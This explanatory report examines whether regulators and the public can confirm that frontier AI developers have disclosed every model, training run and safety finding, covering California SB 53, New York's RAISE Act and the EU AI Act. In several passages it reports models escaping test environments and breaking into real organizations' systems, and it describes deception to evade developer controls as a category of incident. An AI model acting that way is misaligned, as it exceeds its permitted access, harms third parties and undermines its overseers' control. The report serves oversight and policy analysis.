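# Verifying completeness: can outsiders confirm that an AI developer has disclosed every model, training run and safety finding?

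## What does it mean to show that nothing was left out?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish test results, describe safeguards, report accidents and, where the law requires it, file formal statements with governments. Such a statement may include something false or leave something out. Outsiders have fairly good ways to catch a false entry but much poorer ways to catch a missing one. Verifying completeness means giving regulators, other governments or the public good grounds to believe that a developer has disclosed every model, training run and safety finding it was required to disclose.

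Suppose a developer reports four models above a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a legal or contractual duty applies. In this example, the threshold is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single piece of arithmetic. A model here means a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them. A training run is one continuous or linked process of computation that produces or changes those weights, and engineers measure its size in FLOP. Training the usual kind of language model takes roughly six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with a trillion weights trained on twenty trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

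An outsider with enough access could check each of the four. She could confirm that a model exists by loading its weights and running it. She could calculate the FLOP from the size of the model and the quantity of data, and compare the result with the reported figure. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. With two successive checkpoints, the data and the code, she could repeat the training between them and see whether it turns the earlier checkpoint into the later one. She could also rerun a sample of the developer's safety tests. None of this is easy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting data and code built to fool such a repeat of training among the unsolved problems. But these difficulties all arise in checking something she already has.

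Suppose all four models pass. The inspector has learned a lot about them, but she still doesn't know whether there was a fifth. More thorough tests would not help, because a fifth model on other machines would not change the weights of the first four, so every test of them would give the same result whether or not it existed. If the developer trained one of the four on text that the fifth had written, the training data could reveal the fifth, but she would then be investigating beyond the models on the list. Baker and colleagues remark that one could have a perfect set of tests and still be unaware of hidden models that should undergo them.

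### Correctness and completeness

The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency has to verify both in what most states declare to it. The purpose, according to IAEA (2013), is to provide credible assurance that no one has diverted nuclear material from declared activities to weapons and that no undeclared nuclear activities exist. Baker and colleagues apply both terms to AI, where the declarations would cover large computing clusters and how their owners use them.

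A declaration is a developer's formal statement of its models, training runs, risk assessments or incidents. It is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing it was supposed to contain. Let D be the set of models the developer declared and M the set it actually trained above the threshold. Correctness requires that every model in D is also in M and that the details given are right, while completeness requires that every model in M is also in D. Testing correctness means going through D, which the developer has handed over, but testing completeness would mean going through M, and no outsider has a list of M.

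Financial auditors have long dealt with this asymmetry. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed American companies, treats "existence or occurrence" and "completeness" as separate assertions. An auditor checks that recorded sales took place by picking entries from the ledger and looking for the paperwork, and checks that no sale is missing by starting from the paperwork and looking for the entry, which is called tracing. Auditors still get this wrong, even though the method is old and well understood. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, lists drawing sales samples for completeness tests from ledger reports among the common faults in the audits it reviews, and recommends using sales orders or till rolls instead.

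To check that an AI developer has left nothing out, outsiders need records to compare its disclosures with. Candidates include electricity use, chip records, usage logs and the memories of staff, but the developer controls most of these. The records also have to account for everything the developer ran, whereas proving that a model exists takes only the model itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer could prove it had trained no model above a FLOP threshold by verifying every workload in its data centers and showing that the FLOP add up to the centers' whole capacity.

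Even that account covers only the data centers that outsiders know about. Baker and colleagues therefore divide undeclared activity into hidden use of known facilities and use of hidden facilities. They add that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a developer with something to hide will choose the part with the lowest detection probability (the chance that a check would find an omission if there were one).

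### Three different claims

"Nothing was left out" can mean at least three things, and people who ask for it do not always say which they want:

1. The developer reported every model or training run above the threshold.
2. The developer disclosed every worrying safety result.
3. Nobody used a checkpoint that had not gone through review.

Of the three claims, the one about models and training runs is the most closely tied to physical evidence. Frontier training occupies thousands of specialized chips for months, which is hard to do without leaving traces. This sets aside the difficult question of what counts as one model.

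A worrying result may leave hardly any trace. Most such results come from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. In a single evaluation run, a model gets a task inside a controlled environment while the developer logs its actions for review (Fortune, 2026). The log may be one file among millions. Safety findings also include incidents and observations about the company's own conduct. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, covered one that testing the model would not have revealed: for eleven months Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran contractors' exchanges without the filters that screen for help with biological weapons.

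Developers publish findings mainly in two places. A system card describes a model and its test results and comes out when the model is released. A developer safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Some companies issue periodic reports under their frameworks, as Anthropic did in February with *Risk Report* (2026). Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, involves no release and so doesn't call for a system card. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported that Anthropic revealed in a later risk report, on August 14, 2026, that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the company intended this model for internal use only and that the report's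 coverage stopped at July 15. Even if the report left nothing out, it was complete only as of a month earlier. Mowshowitz was on the whole impressed by how much Anthropic had volunteered, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

The claim about checkpoints concerns the order of events, so to establish it an outsider would need to know which checkpoints existed, who ran each of them and when, and when the review took place. Testing public products helps little, because the use in question happens inside the company. It is also unclear what counts as use. Running a dangerous-capability test on a new checkpoint is part of the review, but the checkpoint also acts during the test, and in 2026 some checkpoints under test acted on the real internet.

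A developer can satisfy any one of these claims and fail the others. Our developer that reported four models may have had only those four, but it could still have withheld an alarming test result or let its engineers work with one of the models for weeks before anyone reviewed it.

### Why something goes missing

Now suppose there was a fifth model that the declaration does not mention. Someone may have concealed it or judged it unimportant, everyone may have overlooked it, or it may have fallen outside the definition of what the developer had to report. In each case an outsider sees only a missing row in a table, but the remedy for one is often useless against another.

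To detect concealment, an outsider needs evidence that the people hiding something do not control, such as hardware measurements, a supplier's invoices or the account of a colleague who is willing to talk. Penalties also help, because they can deter people from choosing to conceal. Ordinary audits may not help. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit and warns that the lower two may catch honest errors but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. At the lowest level, which is roughly the best of current practice, auditors take the company's word for most things and cannot detect undisclosed systems or training runs.

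Penalties are much less effective against accidental omissions than deliberate ones. Whistleblowers can't report an omission that nobody noticed, and a company that is penalized for every omission it finds has a reason not to look for them. Inventories, logs that staff cannot forget to fill in, repeated searches, and lenient treatment of late corrections help more.

If the developer saw the item but thought it too minor to report, the dispute is about judgment, which can change. When Anthropic first described a set of break-ins by its models during testing, in July 2026, it called them closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' disposition to behave as intended). By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic published both assessments, but a company that took the July view could fix the faulty test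 environment and decide there was nothing to report. The remedy is for someone else to set the threshold for reporting before the results come in, and for the developer to record what it left out and why.

An item outside the definition of what must be declared is not, strictly speaking, an omission. In the agency's glossary, IAEA (2022), nuclear material is "undeclared" only if the state had a duty to declare it. A state may obtain an exemption for a gram of fissionable material in an instrument's sensor, for example, and that gram then does not count as undeclared. Similarly, a developer that trains a dangerous fifth model with 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP does not have to declare it under a threshold of 10^26. The declaration is complete without that model, so a reader who wants to hear about every dangerous model needs a different rule rather than more inspection. Every rule will leave something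 out, however. Baker and colleagues limit their own scheme to computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, partly because anything finer would intrude on ordinary users, and they concede that small-scale use of a frontier model may also be dangerous.

In practice these reasons overlap. A developer can read a definition narrowly to conceal something, and an overlooked result becomes a concealed one once somebody finds it and doesn't disclose it.

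### What the developer itself knows

The developer itself may often not know whether anything was left out. Brundage and colleagues point out that all but the youngest companies have many models at any one time, including some in development, some that are small and cheap, some that are large and slow, and some with different safeguards for a particular customer or government agency. Developing each model also produces experiments, failed runs, restarts and checkpoints. A single ninety-day run that saves its weights every four hours produces 540 checkpoints. Different teams, and sometimes outside contractors, keep the records for their own purposes, and they may never have had a reason to combine them into one list.

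The break-ins of 2026 show that a developer can be unaware of safety incidents in its own tests until it looks for them. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported three incidents in which a model broke into a real organization's systems, among 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The earliest dated from April. Until the review, neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew that the test machines were online. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins either.

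The count of three was too low. In August, while compiling transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organization, Anthropic's staff found a set that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", a judgment of importance that does not rule out milder incidents.

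The July search missed the fourth incident because it never reached it, not because anyone misread it. A search can only be as complete as the list of places searched, so the developer, like outsiders, has to establish that nothing was left out, in its case from that list.

In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A yes based on the July search would have been sincere but wrong. Any attestation, meaning a developer's signed statement that something is true, carries the same risk if a reviewer relies on it without checking. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor may not rest a conclusion on what company staff tell her, however honest they are. She must also test either the completeness of the data the company gives her or the controls over that data.

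An outsider who finds a gap may not learn the reason for it. Brundage and colleagues observe that if a developer cannot account for part of its own computing, it may be trying to mislead its auditors, or it may simply not understand its own activities.

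## What must AI developers declare, and to whom?

As of December 2026, no law in force in California or the European Union requires an AI developer to file a list of every model it has trained, nor will New York's law when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. These laws mostly require summaries of risk, notices of serious incidents, and reports on models the developer chooses to release. The EU comes closest to requiring a complete list, because a developer must notify the European Commission of each model above a compute threshold, but it is unclear whether this duty covers models the developer does not release.

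| Filing | When | To whom | What the public sees | Includes unreleased models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California: transparency report | On or before release | Developer's own website | The report, minus redactions | No |
| California: summary of risk from internal use | Every three months by default | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing | Yes, if the developer assessed the risk |
| California: critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly totals | Yes |
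| New York, from 2027: disclosure statement | Before developing or operating a model; every two years | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | A list of companies | Names no models at all |
| New York, from 2027: critical safety incident | Within 72 hours | The same office | Anonymized yearly totals | Yes |
| EU: notification of a model | Within two weeks | European Commission | A list of notified or designated models | Unclear |
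| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | Before release | The Commission's AI Office | A summary at most | Mostly no |
| EU: serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | No set publication | Yes, if the Act applies to the model |

### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

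A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report can give little more than the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing all this meets the requirement. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

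SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is for the third party to develop or evaluate it. A company could therefore train a model, use it in every department for a year and send it to outside testers without having to publish a report.

Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. This requirement applies to assessments rather than models. A developer that uses five frontier models internally but has assessed the risk from only three could apparently comply by summarizing those three assessments, without mentioning the other two models.

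A large developer must also publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, which partly addresses this problem because skipping an assessment could breach the framework. But the developer writes the framework itself. The framework must describe how the company reviews assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither California nor New York defines that term. The developer may also replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing.

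Incidents come under a separate duty, with a deadline of 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorized access to model weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.
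4. A model's use of deception to get around its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If a model breaks into another company's computers during a test, as several did in 2026, the incident fits one of the first three categories only if people are hurt or the damage is enormous. It fits the fourth only if the model also deceived its developer. A developer could apparently report every critical safety incident on time and still leave out events that most readers would call safety findings.

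### New York

New York's governor signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the amendments as bringing the act into line with California's. The thresholds, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk are nearly identical in the two laws.

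Unlike California's law, New York's act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, a period that can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs New York's agreement, whereas in California it only has to tell the state. DWT suggests that clients consider whether to seek such an agreement. The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

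The main addition is the disclosure statement, which a large frontier developer must have on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to give the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts for officials. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. Officials can learn from these statements which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, but not how many models each company has.

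The state could probably change that without a new law. The act lets the office set the form of the disclosure statement and says the statement must contain all the information the office requires. It also authorizes the office to make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. Those powers would seem to let the office require a list of frontier models, including unreleased ones, though a developer might contest that. DWT notes that California's agency has no comparable general power to make rules.

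It is unclear whether New York will have the staff to use such a list. The new office, DIGIT, got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened its registration portal on November 10 (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*), and companies have until January 1 to register.

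### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition for this class, or of learning that it will. Article 52, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, requires the notification to include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. In the same notification, the provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

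A company plans the size of a large training run in advance, so it may have to notify the Commission before the run is over. The duty applies to each model separately, and the Commission must publish a list of the models in this class, subject to protection for trade secrets. If every provider complied, the notifications would together cover roughly the set M of the last section, at least for the models that fall under the Act.

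The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to providers that place such models on the EU market, according to European Commission guidance. The Act's definition of these models, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, the Act doesn't cover a model that never reaches the market.

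Kwon and Casper describe how the Act could still cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Act treats an AI system as "put into service" even if the provider supplies it only for its own use. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, adds that a provider who builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Nearly all serious internal use makes a model part of a system, because it involves connecting the model to tools and company infrastructure. On their reading, the exemption for systems built solely for scientific research would not apply to a company that used its model to speed up commercial development.

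This interpretation is reasonable, but it relies heavily on a recital, and recitals guide the reading of a law without creating duties of their own. It also seems to require that the internal use take place in the EU, so a company that ran a model only in its California offices could fairly argue that it had no duty to notify. Kwon and Casper themselves say the key boundaries are untested.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), fills in the details of the EU AI Act. Developers may sign it as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising these models, a framework describing how they manage risk. Before they place a model on the market, they also send the office a Model Report covering the risks they identified and what they did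 about them (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The public gets summaries of these documents only where they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Test results go in the Model Report, so for a model that stays inside the company, the AI Office would mainly have the framework, which Kwon and Casper describe as a high-level account of procedures.

The Act requires providers to inform the AI Office of serious incidents, and the Code sets deadlines. Signatories must report within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and within 15 days for other cases. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government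 Notifications* (2025), signatories must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and incident databases, and must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. The American laws let each developer's own framework determine how it looks for incidents. The European list is useful but covers only sources outside the company, and the incident that Anthropic overlooked in July was in its own transcripts.

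### What could a regulator compare the filings with?

California's Office of Emergency Services can compare a developer's quarterly summary with the developer's earlier summaries, published framework and system cards, all of which come from the developer. The only other sources are incident reports from the public, which the office may have, and concerns that employees report to the state. Comparing the developer's documents may reveal accidental contradictions, but a developer that deliberately left a model out of one document would presumably leave it out of the rest.

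Governments could catch some omissions by sharing filings with each other. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could expose a company that reported a model to New York but not to California, though not one that left the model out of both filings.

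The Commission has stronger formal powers. If it learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified it about, it may designate the model as one on its own initiative. It has also been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls since August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). But it must have some reason to suspect an omission before it can use these powers against one.

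Kwon and Casper treat this as a problem of information asymmetry between companies and regulators. When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, so a regulator will hear of it whatever the company files. None of this happens with a model that only employees use. The regulator then depends on what the company chooses to disclose to learn which internal systems exist, what they can do and how the company uses them.

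Kwon and Casper add that the legal process is circular here. A regulator normally establishes jurisdiction over an activity, then compels disclosure, and then judges whether the company has complied. To establish jurisdiction over an internal model, the regulator needs facts such as the training compute and how the company uses the model, but it can't compel the company to disclose them until it has jurisdiction. New York's disclosure statements help to identify the companies, but not their systems. The quarterly summaries in both states leave out the underlying evaluation data, so the regulator has to accept the company's description. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which submit their trial protocols before the trials begin.

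The conclusion about models is hard to dispute, but the circle is a serious problem mainly for a company that has released nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic sell frontier models, so a regulator can tell without a register that they are frontier developers and, if it has the power, ask what else they have. The revenue test makes the problem worse for companies that have released nothing. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product may have almost no revenue. It is then not a large frontier developer in either state, so it does not have to submit summaries of internal-use risk or a New York disclosure statement, however powerful its models are.

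Internal models do generate some outside signals, because training one takes chips and electricity on a scale that suppliers and utilities notice. Outsiders might infer from this that a company had trained something, but not what the model could do or how the staff used it.

The disclosures of summer 2026 fit their account fairly well. The public learned of Anthropic's unreleased model in August because Anthropic chose to describe it. California's office may have learned of it earlier from a confidential summary, but those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check.

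Even a complete list would go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day through February, training it further and giving it new tools and tasks. By March it may be considerably more capable, though no single change seemed large enough to report. Under all three laws, the developer largely decides what counts as a substantial change. One remedy they discuss is to base duties on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. This would target the risk better than a computation limit would, but a regulator would have to rely on the company's account of what the system does. They also discuss setting such a limit, based on the total computation used to run the model. Outsiders could verify this more easily, though it would catch some harmless systems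 and miss some dangerous ones.

California's legislature seems to have recognized part of this difficulty. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify which developers and models are covered.

### The federal rule that lapsed, and the bills that are pending

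For a little over a year, the United States had a federal reporting duty that was broader in some respects than any of these. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Whether or not they released a model, companies had to report ongoing and planned training, who held the weights and how they were protected, and the results of adversarial safety tests.

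The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The initial threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second in a single data center. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 FLOP at that rate, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum.

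The government could have compared the model reports with those cluster reports. Clusters often belong to cloud companies rather than to the developers that rent them, so some of the evidence would have come from someone other than the developer. Officials could also have asked what a cluster was doing in months when nobody reported any training. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The laws now in force in California and the EU don't require a comparable inventory of clusters, and neither does New York's law.

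US Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025. It would create an evaluation program at the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems to supply code, training data and model weights on request. But officials would have to know what to request and from whom, and the bill's main sanction, a ban on deploying systems that do not comply, applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could use a powerful system internally for years, in technical violation of the bill, without anyone finding out unless an employee spoke up or the company released it. The bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee when they wrote in January 2026.

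Federal policy could also reduce what developers have to file. In an executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets.

Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright of New York are nevertheless trying to go further with a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which they introduced at the end of October 2026. According to *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), companies would report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to speed up the development of later ones. They would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in a model's risk, and state-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments.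 The bill would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, whatever their revenue, including start-ups with no product.

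## What counts as one model or one training run?

A developer's claim that it has reported all its models is neither true nor false until someone settles what counts as one model. The developer's own staff may disagree about that.

Suppose that over several months, a developer trains a base model with a trillion weights on about 13 trillion tokens of text. This stage, called pretraining, takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer then uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Next, it fine-tunes the resulting model, training it further on narrower data, to make one variant for programming and another for biology. Each variant takes another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Finally, the large model generates ten trillion tokens of text, and the developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a new, smaller model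 with 100 billion weights on that text.

An engineer would probably count five trained models. The sales department might count four, because customers will never see the base model, and the press office might call them all one model in several sizes. A declaration that lists one model is complete by the press office's count but omits four of the engineer's five. In the notation of the first section, nobody can tell whether D is missing anything from M until both list the same kind of thing.

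### Seven possible units

The table compares seven things that a rule might count. In its example, the developer saves a checkpoint every four hours. Pretraining takes 90 days, reinforcement learning 30, each variant three and the small model ten. The developer releases everything except the base model and offers each released model in a chat app, a programming tool and an interface for other companies' software.

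| Unit | What it catches | What it misses | Reports in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights file | Every finished set of weights, released or not | Abandoned runs; tools and settings | 5 |
| Checkpoint | Every saved state, including those from abandoned runs | Tools and settings | 816 |
| Named version | Everything a customer can choose | Internal models; updates under an old name | 4 |
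| Model family | Each line of products | All differences within the line | 1 |
| Training run | Failed and abandoned work as well as finished models | Changes that involve no training | 5 |
| Deployed system | Tools, instructions and safeguards | Models that nobody has built into a system | 12 |
| Company | All the developer's computing | Which model did what | 1 |

A weights file is the easiest of these to identify. The developer can compute a hash of it, a short string of characters that changes if even one weight changes, and an inspector can use the hash to confirm that a file is the one declared. But a hash is too sensitive to define a model. Developers often store a copy of the weights at lower numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run, and the copy has a different hash even though it behaves almost identically. Counting by hash, one such copy of each released model would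 raise the total from five to nine.

Checkpoints matter because models can do harm before they are finished. The incident that Anthropic overlooked in July involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, so a list of released versions would have included Opus 4.6 but not the checkpoint that broke in. But 816 reports on a few months' work would overwhelm a regulator, and most would describe weights nearly identical to those in the previous report. A more practical rule might require developers to log every checkpoint and file full reports only on those that someone used.

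Counting training runs includes failed models that were never released. If the developer had stopped after pretraining because the base model did something alarming, there would be no product or name to count, and perhaps no file if someone had deleted the weights, but the run would still count. However, it is hard to decide where a run ends. The example has five runs if each stage is separate, but only two if all the linked work on the large model counts as one. A rule also needs a minimum size, or it will include every small experiment.

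The case for counting deployed systems is that a model's danger often depends on what it is connected to. A model that only produces text can't break into a computer unless other software carries out its commands. California's legislature considered this in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed before signing the narrower SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One version of SB 1047 defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software, according to a California Assembly analysis. This definition makes engineering sense, but customers build systems too, so requiring a report on each one could produce thousands of reports about the same weights.

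### What the laws count

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the total computation behind a foundation model, the statute's term for a general-purpose model. In the text that AGORA reproduces, that total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". In the example, no single stage reaches 10^26, but pretraining and reinforcement learning together come to 1.1 × 10^26, so the model becomes a frontier model about two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. If the threshold applied to each stage separately, a developer could avoid it by dividing the work into smaller stages.

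The law is less clear about the variants. Each inherits the 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP behind it and is therefore above the threshold. Releasing one requires a transparency report if it is new or "substantially modified", but the statute leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides what is substantial. A developer that considers light fine-tuning insubstantial could publish one report, while a stricter one would publish three. SB 1047 would have taken part of this decision away from developers. In the version the Assembly analyzed, a fine-tuned model counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning used more computation than a threshold set by a state agency.

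The EU's AI Act also adds up computation, but with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the base model passes an eighth of the way through pretraining. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run, and whatever the provider does to the model afterward, before or after release, belongs to the same model. Reinforcement learning and the two variants therefore do not count as separate models.

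The small model had its own pretraining, so it is a separate model, but whether it passes 10^25 FLOP depends on whether generating its training data counts. A recital of the Act includes the generation of synthetic data (text that a model produces for use in training) in training computation. Running a model takes about two FLOP per weight per token, so the large model needed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to generate the ten trillion tokens. Training the small model on them took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but including the generation brings the total to 2.6 × 10^25.

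The guidelines treat modifications by another company differently. As a rule of thumb, that company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Suppose a second company had bought the base model and done the reinforcement learning itself. Its 3 × 10^25 would exceed a third of the base model's 8 × 10^25, which is about 2.7 × 10^25, so it would have a new model and the duties that come with one. If the original developer did the same training and produced the same weights, the result would not count as a new model.

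The one-third rule also requires the second company to know how much computation the original model took. If it can't know or estimate this, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that used 4 × 10^24 FLOP to make the biology variant would exceed this substitute limit, even though it would be far below the limit based on the large model's actual figure. Developers usually keep these figures secret, so the substitute could apply often. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and EU courts could interpret it differently.

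Splitting the work between companies has the opposite effect in California, where a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, enough computation to pass the threshold on its own. If one company spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a model and another spends 3 × 10^25, the model apparently counts as a frontier model but neither company counts as a frontier developer, so neither has to report it.

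| Rule | Reportable models if one company does everything | Reportable models if a second company buys the base model and does the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any single stage above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 0 |
| California: total above 10^26 FLOP | 1 to 3 | Apparently 0 |
| EU: total above 10^25 FLOP, including synthetic data | 2 | 3 |

### Where the count breaks down

Training a small model on a large one's outputs is called distillation, and it can transfer much of the large model's ability without transferring its computation. In California, the small model in the example has a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.6 × 10^25 if the total includes generating the large model's outputs, regardless of how much it learned from the large model, which has a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Adding the large model's total to every model that learned from it would be too broad, because much ordinary web text now comes from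 AI models. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, before later amendments, instead counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. That would cover serious distillation, although a developer that distills a competitor's model may not know whether that model was above the threshold.

Merging is harder to count, because it uses almost no computation. Developers can average the weights of several variants of one base model and sometimes get a model that combines their abilities. Suppose a developer makes ten variants of the 8 × 10^25 base, spending 10^25 FLOP on each. Each variant totals 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below California's threshold, but producing the merged model took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in all. SB 53 refers to modifications to "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and doesn't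 explain how to add up the computation when there are ten. A court might well count all ten, but a developer wanting to avoid reporting could argue for counting only one.

A model that is trained continuously has no point at which it is finished. Suppose the developer adds 10^24 FLOP of training every week and keeps selling the model under the same name. Each update adds at most one percent to the total, but after a year the updates add up to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost half of the model's original training compute. Under the one-third rule, a customer who did this much training would have created a new model. When the original provider does it, the Commission treats it as the same model throughout, while in California whether it counts as a new model depends on the developer's framework.

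A list of product names would show one unchanged entry for the whole year. Outsiders can ask a product the same questions every week and notice when the answers change, but they can't tell from this what the developer did. New instructions or a new filter can change a product's behavior without any training, and new training can have little effect on the answers to those particular questions.

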